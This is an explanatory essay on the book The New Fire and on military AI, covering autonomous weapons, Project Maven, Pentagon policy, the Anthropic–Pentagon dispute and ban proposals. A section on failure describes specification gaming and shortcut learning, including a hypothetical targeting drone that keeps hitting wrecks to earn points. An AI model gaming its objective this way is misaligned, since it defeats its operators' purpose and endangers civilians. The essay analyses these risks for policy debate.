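# The New Fire on military AI, autonomous weapons and AI in cyber operations

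## The book, its authors and their account of how AI fails, 2019–2022

*The New Fire: War, Peace, and Democracy in the Age of AI* is a book by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie about how artificial intelligence affects war and the rivalry between states. MIT Press published it in March 2022. The title compares AI to fire, which people can use to heat a house or burn it down. A short review by the IET, the British engineering institution, reports that Buchanan and Imbrie were dissatisfied with the common comparison to electricity. People have had a couple of centuries to make electricity safe, cheap and reliable, but nobody has yet done that for AI.

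Both men worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre. Buchanan studied cyber operations, directed the centre's CyberAI Project and had already written *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* and *The Hacker and the State*. Imbrie's field was diplomacy and alliances. According to his CSET profile, he served on the State Department's policy planning staff and as a speechwriter to Secretary of State John Kerry between 2013 and 2017, worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and wrote a first book on American foreign policy, *Power on the Precipice*.

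Buchanan and Imbrie finished the book before either of them entered government, and the views in it are their own. The text is therefore somewhat older than its publication date, and it predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Buchanan joined the White House in 2021, starting in its Office of Science and Technology Policy. He also held a post on the National Security Council, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's short biography *Ben Buchanan*, and was special adviser on AI from June 2023 to January 2025. Imbrie went to the State Department and advised the US Mission to the United Nations on cyber and emerging technology. Buchanan has since returned to Johns Hopkins and Imbrie to Georgetown.

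The book has ten chapters in three parts. "Ignition" explains the technology in the chapters "Data", "Algorithm", "Compute" and "Failure". "Fuel" covers its uses in the chapters "Inventing", "Killing", "Hacking" and "Lying". "Wildfire" contains "Fear" and "Hope". The chapters that matter for military AI are "Failure", "Killing" (on autonomous weapons), "Hacking" and "Lying" (on disinformation).

The book's central question is whether AI favours autocracies over democracies. James Voorhees, in *BOOK REVIEW*, a piece for the security site The Cipher Brief, adds a related theme, whether China has an advantage over the West. The argument for autocracies is that they can automate surveillance at home and order companies to work for the army, and that they worry less about the ethics of a weapon. The authors call this too fatalistic, because democracies have more innovative economies and can agree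 among themselves on rules for using the technology. Voorhees thinks the authors, if anything, understate the obstacles facing Xi Jinping. The US Army instructor John Ringquist (2024), in *The New Fire*, a review for the journal Joint Force Quarterly, identifies the book's recurring theme that technology does not determine its own outcome. He also notes an assumption that autocratic regimes will have fewer qualms about machines that take human life.

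### Evangelists, warriors and Cassandras

Buchanan and Imbrie sort the people who argue about AI into three camps. Evangelists stress its benefits and want everyone to share them. Warriors want it for national security. Cassandras, named after the Greek prophet whose true warnings nobody believed, warn of disaster. In the chapter on algorithms, Buchanan and Imbrie describe how the evangelists and warriors drew apart. AI had mostly interested engineers who wanted their systems to perform better. Once the algorithms improved, evangelists applied them to scientific problems, while warriors inside governments looked for an advantage over rival nations.

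Many evangelists want little to do with military AI. Voorhees writes that Google discovered this when it began work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to drone footage. Warriors want AI that helps to deter and win wars. Reimagining the Future's *The New Fire* (2022), a blogger's summary of the book, links their reasoning to a long history in which nearly every military since the Byzantines has been ready to burn its enemies with some kind of flame. Cassandras think AI is less useful and more dangerous than its promoters expect, which is a reason to keep it away from weapons.

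The sharpest disagreement is over lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Militaries can also keep a human "in the loop", where a person must approve each attack, or "on the loop", where a person supervises and can stop it. According to Voorhees, the debate is mostly between warriors and Cassandras, who disagree about whether anyone can manage the risks. Warriors also argue that China has few moral constraints and will gain an advantage if it builds these weapons and the United States does not.

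That last argument depends on the weapons working. If Cassandras are right about how often AI fails, a country that rushes it into the field may be taking on a liability, and autocracies' lack of scruple would help them less than it appears to. The answer to the book's central question therefore depends in large part on its account of failure.

In Bocconi University's *Humans Lead AI Triad*, an interview about the 2024 Italian edition, Imbrie qualifies the scheme, calling all three viewpoints legitimate and saying that they overlap. A person can care about national security and still support testing and safety work. This seems right, and it makes the camps more useful for classifying arguments than people.

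### From data to a trained system

Buchanan had set out the mechanics in a 2020 paper, CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. In the older style of AI, experts supplied knowledge and programmers encoded it. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, drew heavily on advice from grandmasters. A machine-learning system instead extracts its rules from examples, and it needs three ingredients:

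- Data supply the examples, such as photographs with labels or large quantities of text.
- An algorithm compares the system's guesses with the examples and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to bring the next guesses closer.
- Computing power makes it possible to repeat that adjustment often enough for the errors to shrink.

The paper's example is GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI. Engineers assembled almost a trillion words, filtered them to about 540 gigabytes, and used the filtered text to set 175 billion parameters for predicting the next word. The calculations ran for days on high-performance computers. In the end, 88% of readers found some of the system's text convincingly human.

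Such a system follows a rule produced by training rather than one written by a person. The rule fits the training examples but may not be the one the engineers wanted, and most of the failures below start from that mismatch.

### How the failures would carry over to weapons

The authors published a five-point summary of the book in July 2022, *Forget robots taking jobs, these researchers compare AI to fire*. All the failures they describe there are civilian. They discuss military uses under a different point, on competition between states: drones that loiter above a battlefield, missiles that select their own targets, and proposals to let AI launch nuclear weapons. The targeting cases that follow illustrate how the civilian failures would carry over to targeting, and none comes from the authors.

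AI systems can learn bias from their training data. Amazon built a résumé-screening tool using its own hiring data and tried to avoid gender bias, but the tool overwhelmingly recommended men, and Amazon scrapped it. The system had been trained to treat people's past decisions as correct, so it reproduced them. Buchanan and Imbrie also mention an algorithm that regularly denied healthcare to people of colour, and facial recognition, which performs far worse for some groups. American police have arrested innocent Black people because of false matches.

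Facial recognition is the closest parallel to targeting, though a mistake in targeting can lead to a strike rather than an arrest. A targeting system might learn from records in which analysts have marked people as combatants or civilians. If the analysts tended to count any young man near a fighter's house as a fighter, the system will do the same to thousands of people and attach a score that looks objective. Amazon could compare its hiring tool's choices with the applications it had received, but an army that has hit a house often cannot find out who was inside, so a mistaken label may go back into the training data as a success.

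Opacity is the difficulty of telling why an AI system produced a given output. Buchanan and Imbrie compare the machine to a lazy schoolchild who gets the right answer but rarely shows any work. An officer who must approve an attack might see a box around a figure on a screen and a score of 94%, with no way to find out whether the score is based on a rifle or a shovel. The officer is in the loop but has little to go on except the system's past record. Opacity also makes it hard for investigators to tell, after a mistaken strike, whether the error was a fluke or will happen again. Many advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons propose a standard called meaningful human control, which requires enough human understanding and authority over each use of force. An officer who cannot tell what the score is based on lacks much of that understanding, despite having the authority to approve the attack.

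Specification gaming means meeting the literal goal a system was given while defeating its purpose. Voorhees uses the example of Mickey Mouse's broom in *Fantasia*, which keeps fetching water as instructed until the room floods. People leave assumptions out of their instructions, and the machine has no access to them. *The New Fire* uses medical examples of its own. A system designed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to identify the hospital instead, because one hospital usually had sicker patients. Another, meant to recognise skin cancer, learned to look for rulers, because dermatologists often lay one beside a lesion that worries them.

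Many researchers would call the medical cases "shortcut learning" and reserve "specification gaming" for systems that take actions to earn a score. The two problems are closely related, and both could plausibly occur in military systems. If most of the confirmed missile launchers in a set of training images came from one satellite, a launcher detector might learn to recognise that satellite's images. A drone whose software earns points for each vehicle it hits might keep attacking wrecks, which are easy to hit because they do not move.

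According to *The New Fire*, people noticed the problems with the X-ray and skin-cancer systems before deployment, and nobody can know how many similar cases have gone undetected. Mind Matters' *If AI Is Like Fire, Let's Not Get Left With Its Ashes* (2022) quotes this passage to support keeping a human in the loop. That inference is a little hasty, because people caught these faults by examining the systems before anyone relied on them. A doctor who approved one X-ray reading at a time could have seen mostly correct answers and suspected nothing, so a human in the loop is a poor substitute for that earlier examination.

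Another weakness is brittleness, a system's tendency to fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. A cancer detector that relies on rulers will miss cancers in a clinic where nobody uses them. Battlefield conditions change with the season, with smoke, with a new camera, or when fighters swap uniforms for ordinary clothes. Armies also always face an enemy trying to change conditions so that their systems fail, a problem hospitals seldom have. Voorhees notes that the book covers attacks on machine learning itself. Good results on a test range probably overstate a targeting system's performance more than good trial results overstate a medical system's.

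### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the book. Suppose 100,000 people live in an area and 1,000 of them are combatants. A classifier, meaning a program that sorts cases into categories, flags 99% of the combatants and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians. It flags 990 combatants (99% of 1,000) and 990 civilians (1% of 99,000), so despite these low error rates, half of the 1,980 people it flags are civilians.

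In general, combatants make up *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*) of the list, where *p* is the combatants' share of the population, *s* is the share of combatants that the classifier flags and *f* is the share of civilians that it flags. The table shows this share under different conditions.

| Situation | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Combatants' share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions, 1% civilian error rate | 990 | 990 | 50% |
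| New conditions, 3% civilian error rate | 990 | 2,970 | 25% |
| Original error rates, only 100 combatants in 100,000 people | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Civilian error rate of 1 in 900 | 990 | 110 | 90% |

Brittleness causes the fall from 50% to 25%. The classifier's overall accuracy, the share of all people it sorts correctly, drops only from 99% to about 97%, so a commander who watches that figure will see little wrong. In the 9% case, the classifier still works properly, but someone has taken it to a place with fewer combatants.

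The other failures make this worse. A person in the loop would have to reject half the names on the original list, and three quarters after conditions changed, without knowing why the system flagged each one. If the analysts who labelled the test data shared the bias of those who labelled the training data, the 1% figure is too low, because some wrongly flagged civilians count as correct hits. An army would presumably check a flag against other intelligence before acting on it, which can help a great deal, provided the other sources do not make the same mistakes.

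### Battlefield evidence and the pressure to adopt

Outsiders have little evidence for judging how far these failures have lessened in fielded systems. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast from March 2026, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss the war in Iran, which the programme's introduction describes as America's first full-scale AI war. According to the introduction, key details of the war remain largely hidden from the public. Its questions include how well AI really performs on the battlefield and whether guardrails can prevent fatal errors. Buchanan and Imbrie's account of failure raises much the same questions.

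AI has become far more capable since 2022, and lower error rates would help a lot, as the last row of the table shows. There is less reason to expect better models alone to fix the other problems. A more powerful algorithm will still learn from wrong labels, civilians will still greatly outnumber combatants in most places, and the enemy will still adapt. Without error rates from actual operations, nobody outside the military can say which failures have become less common.

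Buchanan has lately stressed the danger of moving too slowly. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said that events had confirmed his 2021 views on AI's importance for national security and the central role of computing power. He fears a repeat of what happened with the tank, which Britain and France invented during the First World War and Germany used to advance across Europe in the Second. He wants the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to put new commercial models to work quickly, though he accepts that organisations that make life-and-death decisions will move somewhat more slowly than a start-up. Earlier that year, in Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025), he said he wanted the United States to have some national security applications "before China does, full stop".

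This is close to the warriors' position. It is compatible with taking failure seriously, since a military can adopt a system quickly and also test it hard, but both jobs have to be done in the same months, often by the same engineers.

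## Autonomous weapons and the speed of war, 2017–2026

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to develop software that would pick out people and vehicles in drone video, because its drones recorded far more than analysts could watch. Early versions were poor. According to Lawfare, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, although an algorithm once spotted someone hiding in the bushes during a live raid whom all the human screeners had missed. Many potential users were reluctant, but Maven reached over 60 sites in 2018, including at least eight in Afghanistan, and its algorithms moved on from drone video to text, photographs and security cameras.

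Google was one of the contractors. In April 2018 its employees wrote in a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai: "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war" (quoted in Neuron Makers' *Weaponization*, an online history of AI). They asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy against such work. Google chose not to renew the contract and published AI principles that included a promise not to build weapons, which it dropped in February 2025.

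According to Ringquist, the chapter "Inventing" compares this episode with China's strategy of civil-military fusion, under which the state made technology companies serve its needs. Voorhees writes that the Chinese Communist Party can compel any company to work with the state. The Pentagon has to ask companies for their cooperation, and Google refused.

The refusal seems to have hurt the United States less than the comparison suggests, because other companies wanted the work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, finds that Pentagon contracts with AI specialists have grown exponentially since Maven began, with Palantir and Anduril in the lead. Maven's successor, the Maven Smart System, now operates in every US military command, according to The Wire China. A country with many capable AI companies can do without one of them, but a refusal would do more harm if only two or three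 firms could build what its army needed.

### Can anyone manage the risks?

Maven finds things for people to look at, but the dispute in the chapter "Killing", which Voorhees outlines, is about weapons that attack without human approval. The Cassandras object that these machines will kill people by mistake and that nobody can manage the risk. They also object on moral grounds that a machine should not decide to kill a person with no human in the loop. Test results could in principle answer the first objection, but the second applies even to an accurate machine.

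The warriors reply that militaries can manage the risks. They also argue that autonomous weapons give an advantage to whoever has them, that China, with few moral constraints, will build them, and that American restraint would not change China's mind. They conclude that restraint would leave the United States weaker without making anyone safer. The third claim is implicit in Voorhees's summary and deserves the most scrutiny, because the purpose of arms control is to change the other side's mind.

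Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on these weapons, made a fuller case for managing the risks in a March 2026 interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He pointed out that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. One example is the Phalanx, a large rapid-fire gun on warships. When more missiles approach than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that finds and shoots them. Horowitz also argued that soldiers care more than anyone that their weapons work, because their lives depend on them. He finds the ethical objections unpersuasive if a machine hits its intended target more often than an exhausted 18-year-old would and a human remains accountable for using it.

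The point about incentives is valid but limited. Soldiers have the strongest reasons to prevent failures that hurt soldiers, yet these failures still happen. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The incentive is weaker when the victims are civilians. Horowitz himself described an older missile that homes in on radar signals after launch and will destroy the radar even if it is on the roof of a school. The warriors' case is therefore much stronger for a ship shooting down missiles at sea than for a drone hunting fighters in a town.

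### Do autocracies have fewer qualms?

The book's argument about China assumes, as Ringquist noticed, that autocratic regimes will worry less about machines taking human life. Civil-military fusion gives this assumption some support, since engineers with qualms have no obvious way to act on them. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, gave a different reason why autocracies might want autonomous weapons more, in remarks reposted by the blog chatainews (2024). He argued that the weapons are cheap and suit a state with plenty of money, a supply chain and few skilled people, which describes rich autocracies better than democracies. By this reasoning, autocracies would want the weapons more even if they had the same scruples as democracies.

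Much evidence points the other way. The 40 militaries include those of many democracies. Ukraine, fighting for survival, has built autonomy into its attack drones. On the Carnegie Endowment podcast, Manson described a secret American programme to turn jet skis into autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). China has endorsed a ban at the UN talks in Geneva, but the ban would cover a class of these weapons defined so narrowly that China may have given up nothing by endorsing it.

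None of this evidence measures qualms directly, and a government's statements are a poor guide to what its army is building. Still, military need seems to predict automation better than regime type does. Democracies initially automated defenses against missiles that arrived too fast for a crew to shoot down, and later automated drones when enemy jamming cut them off from their pilots.

### How speed removes people from decisions

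Suppose an artillery crew fires and drives away within five minutes. An enemy that needs ten minutes to detect the gun, identify it, get approval and strike will always miss. If software cuts detection and identification from eight minutes to one, the whole sequence takes three minutes and the strike kills the crew before it can leave. The crew's own side then has to match that pace or lose its guns. Approval and the strike take up two of the three minutes, so once both armies have automated the rest, human approval is the obvious place left for a commander to save time. People move from approving each strike ("in the loop") to supervising the system and stepping in when needed ("on the loop"), and eventually events move too quickly for them to step in.

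Volume has the same effect as haste. The average time available for each target is

minutes per target = 60 × reviewers × hours ÷ targets

where the hours are those each reviewer works in a day and the targets are those they must approve in that day. Israel's campaigns in Gaza supply real figures for the last term. The Guardian reported in December 2023 that Israel had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 429 a day, against 5,000 to 6,000 in the 51 days of the 2014 war, or about 108 a day at the midpoint. The number of reviewers is not public, so the table assumes 20 people working 12 hours each.

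| Tempo | Targets a day | Average time per target |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2014 | 108 | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Gaza, first 35 days, 2023 | 429 | 34 minutes |
| Ten times the 2023 tempo (hypothetical) | 4,290 | 3 minutes 21 seconds |

To keep the 2014 standard at the 2023 tempo, the army would need about 80 reviewers instead of 20. An army that can buy thousands of bombs can afford to train 60 more officers, so the loss of review time is partly a choice. Review time also varies widely around the average. Staff can study a bridge or a barracks for months before a war, but they may have a minute to review a truck carrying a rocket.

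People do not always use the time they have. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, a program for identifying suspected militants, and had handled dozens a day. Sixty such checks take 20 minutes, so a shortage of time can hardly explain the haste by itself. Trust in the machine probably explains some of it. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

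A few extra minutes can matter a great deal. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gave 80,000 Hours the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose screen showed five American nuclear missiles approaching in September 1983. Petrov judged the alarm using information from outside the system that raised it. He knew the satellite system was new and distrusted it, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He telephoned the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and then reported a malfunction.

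### Flash war

Scharre, of the Washington think tank CNAS, takes the argument about speed further than most. His 2018 Foreign Policy article, *A Million Mistakes a Second*, describes a "battlefield singularity", a term Chinese military academics use for the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decision-making. He draws a comparison with the stock market, where trading algorithms react to one another in milliseconds and occasionally cause a flash crash, such as the one in May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. In a flash war, one side's machines would classify a movement as an attack and respond, the other side's machines would respond to that, and the fighting would escalate before any commander understood what had started it.

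Financial exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too violently. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that war has no equivalent body to call a timeout. He also doubts that machines can follow the kind of order that governments give in a crisis, such as to use force in self-defence but not start a war, though a human officer can interpret such an order.

The New Fire repeats a question from Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, about what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make faster but worse decisions. The question is a problem for both the Cassandras, who hope that militaries won't buy unreliable weapons, and the warriors, whose race could end with every side using machines it doesn't trust.

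The stock market is an imperfect model, however, because a trade takes effect at once, while a drone takes minutes to reach its target and somebody might recall it on the way. Most of today's automation is also defensive, and shooting down an incoming missile rarely leads to escalation. Scharre expects the singularity to take several decades, and Rodriguez, who interviewed him in October 2025, gives the same timescale in her summary.

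The flash-war argument is Scharre's, and neither Voorhees nor Ringquist attributes anything like it to Buchanan and Imbrie. Ringquist mentions an "ever-tightening decision cycle", but the phrase is his own, and he uses it to explain why AI tempts commanders.

### Ukraine and Iran

In Ukraine, people are losing control of some weapons because of jamming rather than speed. Pilots fly small attack drones by video feed, and Russian jamming cuts the link. Some units use fibre-optic cables several kilometres long instead, but these can snap. Horowitz told Schneider that others have given the drone enough autonomy to fly the last kilometre alone, perhaps with a library of the targets it is allowed to hit.

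Whether such a drone counts as a lethal autonomous weapon depends on whether a person chose the target. If the pilot picked out a tank before the link failed, the software is only steering. If the drone searches for and picks a tank that no person has seen, it has selected the target itself. The same aircraft can do either, which will make any rule hard to verify. Scharre said in October 2025 that people still flew most of the tens of thousands of drones at the front by remote control, and that the drones did not yet cooperate with one another in the swarms he expects.

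The war in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was mainly a test of AI that recommends targets. Manson said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the United States was using Maven in combat on a larger scale than ever before. Maven Smart System is a kind of dashboard that combines classified and public information about enemy forces and, as Horowitz describes it, may offer commanders increasingly specific courses of action. Although a person still decides, Horowitz worries about this use of AI more than about a rogue drone swarm because of automation bias, the habit of trusting an algorithm more than its record justifies. Officers in the field have training and procedures to restrain them, but senior leaders may have neither.

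On the first day of the war a strike hit an Iranian girls' school. Somebody or something made a disastrous error, but it is hard to count the strike as evidence about AI without knowing which part of the process failed. An out-of-date map or a careless analyst could have produced the same result. A review of Manson's book in The Spectator Australia nonetheless treats the strike as proof that such systems will always make disastrous errors.

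The line between recommending and choosing is clear in principle and worth keeping, but in practice it depends on whether the officer evaluates the recommendation before approving it. An officer makes a decision when they study a recommendation for half an hour, but mostly just passes it on when they approve it after 20 seconds.

### Directive 3000.09

American policy has never required a human in the loop, although senior officers often talk as if it did. The governing document is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines autonomous weapons in essentially the usual way. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before fielding. The appropriate level depends on the weapon, and for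 a Phalanx it may mean one person with a switch.

Horowitz stressed to Schneider that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. The duty to tell combatants from civilians, and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, comes from the law of war and would still apply if the directive were repealed. Schneider asked what good that duty would do if leaders ordered unlawful killings and nobody inspected them. Horowitz answered that the problem would then be the Pentagon's failure to obey the law rather than AI, and that it would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all. He is mostly right, but autonomy removes one of the checks he is relying on, because a drone can't refuse an illegal order as a soldier can.

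In July 2026, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and called for updated definitions. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building a command to use these weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), officials plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October.

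### Anthropic and the Department of War

The question of whether a company may refuse the military arose again in early 2026, and this time the government was less willing to accept a refusal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplied the Pentagon, by then also called the Department of War, but would not allow it to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use, as Open Magazine's *The Claude War* recounts, and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The relationship collapsed just before the fighting in Iran started, yet American forces used Anthropic's technology at the start of hostilities, according to reporting cited in CNAS's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

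Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer on weapons than their dispute suggested. Horowitz said that Anthropic accepted autonomous weapons in general and objected only that large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude, were not reliable enough to run them. He agreed, and as far as he knew the Pentagon had not asked to use them that way. He also had some sympathy for a technical compromise that would let the military use Claude only through remote data centres, which a weapon cannot reach once it loses its data link. This would keep Claude out of the drone itself, but a model in a data centre could still choose the target before launch. If nobody reviewed that choice, the model and the drone together would amount to an autonomous weapon.

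On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that its designation as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon may still stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it may not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or bar its own contractors from unrelated business with the company. A narrower case was still pending in a Washington appeals court at the end of August, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

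This complicates the book's contrast between Maven and civil-military fusion. An American administration tried to punish a company for its scruples about weapons. The attempt was closer to the Chinese model than anything that happened to Google in 2018, but a court stopped it. The remaining difference between the two systems is that an American company can sue the government and win, whether or not the government has qualms.

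### The tank

Buchanan's comparison with the tank, which Britain and France invented and Germany learned to use, is part of this argument about adoption. In an interview that ChinaTalk published at the start of January 2026, he divided the contest with China into three parts, which were building the best models, spreading them around the world, and putting them to work in national security. America could win the first and still fall behind in the third. He said its lead in computing power only gives it time, and if it wastes that time "we get zero points". He wanted someone to do for AI what Admiral Hyman Rickover did for nuclear propulsion in the US Navy.

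Scharre agrees with much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that in most military revolutions, finding the best way to use a technology matters more than getting it first. But using it well includes knowing where to keep people in charge, and an army that hurries may be late to learn where that is.

The US government has since moved much closer to Buchanan's position, with Trump's order in June and the new command in the autumn. Hegseth also drew a historical comparison, naming the team setting up the command Project Agincourt after the battle of 1415 in which English longbows beat a larger French army. Vincent points out that France went on to win that war. Germany also lost the war in which it used tanks so well, so being first to apply a weapon may be worth less than either comparison implies.

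## Whether to ban autonomous weapons: the authors and the arms-control campaign, 2013–2026

It is unclear whether Buchanan and Imbrie favour a ban on autonomous weapons. Voorhees describes the quarrel between Cassandras and warriors but does not say that the authors take a side, and the recommendations he singles out concern education and immigration. Ringquist reports that they want core values to shape how developers create algorithms, which is compatible with a ban, with regulation or with neither. Buchanan's later calls for the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly are also compatible with outlawing machines that hunt individual people.

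Imbrie did take a public position before the book on how rival armies should handle the dangers of military AI. In a 2019 brief for CSET, *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, Imbrie and Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, warned that armies might rush unsafe or untested systems into the field to gain an advantage. Their example was Poseidon, a self-navigating, nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia reportedly planned to deploy by 2027. Their 2020 Defense One article, *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, opens with such a drone losing its way and entering another state's waters.

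### Cooperation between rivals

The article, which CSET also published, neither calls for a ban nor argues against one. Imbrie and Kania propose confidence-building measures, which are steps short of a treaty that lower the risk of accident or misreading. They would start with the easiest:

- American, Chinese and Russian experts agree on definitions and core concepts.
- Researchers review best practice together and work on selected topics, such as standards for testing autonomous vehicles.
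- Unofficial experts, sometimes joined by officials, discuss specific technical problems, including how systems cope with unfamiliar conditions and how people can supervise them.
- Governments add AI safety to their existing talks on cyber security and nuclear weapons, and their armed forces eventually discuss testing.
- If all this goes well, rivals share some safety research, such as failsafe mechanisms.

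Although cooperation can prevent accidents and miscalculation, they concede that it may also make a rival's systems more reliable and so help the rival deploy them faster. They add that the sharing could be one-sided and that participants would need to guard against espionage.

The size of this drawback depends on how much each country cares about reliability when it decides whether to field a weapon, a question that Imbrie and Kania left to other researchers. If a rival will field its drones whether or not they work properly, helping with safety just makes accidents rarer, but if it is holding them back until they work, the help leads it to field them. Suppose a rival fields 100 drones, each with a 2% chance of causing an accident in a year, so that two accidents are expected. Halving the risk cuts the expected number to one, but if the rival then feels confident enough to field 300 drones,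 the number rises to three.

What the rivals share also matters. Imbrie and Kania cite the precedent of the permissive action link, a coded lock against unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, which the United States developed during the Cold War and offered to share. The lock makes a warhead safer without making it more destructive. A reliable way to recall a drone would be similar, but better target recognition would not, because it would help a weapon find tanks as well as avoid school buses.

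### The campaign's case

Arms-control advocates wanted much more than this. In 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and demanded a pre-emptive ban on weapons that "select and attack targets without any human intervention" (quoted in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Two years later AI and robotics researchers published an open letter, supported by Stephen Hawking among others, calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition* introduced a debate on the letter by noting that some people expected these weapons to commit fewer atrocities than soldiers.

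The advocates' legal argument starts from an army's duties to civilians under the law of war. An officer who orders a strike on a particular building can consider who is likely to be inside at that hour, but one who launches an autonomous weapon provides only a general description of a target and may not know what the weapon will hit, or when or where. The officer then has difficulty weighing the harm to bystanders. The objection grows stronger the longer the weapon operates and the larger the area it covers.

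Their second argument, which Human Rights Watch has pressed especially hard, is about accountability. A war-crimes conviction generally requires proof that a person intended the crime or knew about it. If a weapon unexpectedly attacks a wedding, the commander can say nobody could have foreseen it, the programmer never chose the target, and a court cannot punish the machine. This makes Horowitz's condition that a human remain accountable harder to meet than it sounds. A state can still owe compensation, and a court might convict a commander who knew the weapon was unreliable. These remedies work best when investigators can reconstruct what happened, which opaque software makes difficult.

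Advocates frame the moral objection in terms of human dignity. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2022) says that autonomous weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes". In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell goes further, saying that one side of the debate would reinterpret any norm that slows the race for new weapons, while the other holds that fundamental moral principles are not open to reinterpretation. A sceptic can answer that an artillery crew does not deliberate about each person under its shells either. But most states have banned anti-personnel mines, which also kill whoever triggers them, so there is a legal precedent for the idea that some killing is too mechanical to allow.

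Finally, advocates worry about proliferation. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has long argued that weapons without human operators can be scaled up like weapons of mass destruction, because an attacker can launch as many as it can buy. Imbrie and Kania share part of this fear. They expect most professional militaries to act broadly within the laws of war but doubt that terrorists or criminals would. A treaty would not bind those groups, but it could reduce the factories and stockpiles that might supply them.

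### The two-tier approach

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked governments to negotiate a binding treaty by 2026. Their *Joint call* asked for a ban on some autonomous weapons and regulation of the rest. This two-tier approach is narrower than the campaign's 2013 demand.

The ICRC (2026) supports a version in which the first tier would prohibit weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of breaking the law of war, including unpredictable weapons and those that target people directly. In a March paper, the ICRC (2026) lists the restrictions it wants in the second tier, which would limit the types of target and how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon may operate. They would also allow its use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and require supervision by people who can intervene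 in time and switch it off.

Under these rules a navy could keep its Phalanx guns, since a crew supervises them. A drone that searches for soldiers would be illegal even in an empty desert, since it targets people. One that searches for tanks would be legal in the desert but not in a town. If the pilot of a Ukrainian drone had already chosen the target, the treaty would probably not cover the drone's steering software.

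The last restriction would greatly limit armies, because civilians live in or near most of the places they fight over. But an army that keeps the weapon away from civilians does not have to rely on a classifier's accuracy.

### Definition, verification and the absent powers

Sceptics have asked from the start which weapons a ban would cover. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* contrasts the Phalanx with a drone that circles an area and dives into the first radar emitter it detects. Both pick their own targets, and militaries have long owned both. The two-tier approach answers the sceptics fairly well, because a weapon can fall under a broad definition without automatically being illegal.

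States have nevertheless fought over the wording. The UN expert group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Read literally, the "and" could exempt a weapon if a person performed any one of these tasks. The group adopted its final report in September 2026. A month later, EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) asked in its subtitle whether the result was "Consensus Without Agreement".

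Another objection is that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. A post for the Council on Foreign Relations argues that autonomous systems could call off an attack when their sensors detect civilians, and could use less explosive because they fight at close range. Those benefits are plausible, but an army could put the same sensors and smaller warheads on a weapon that needs human approval. The humanitarian case for removing that approval is strong only when the data link fails or there is no time to ask a person.

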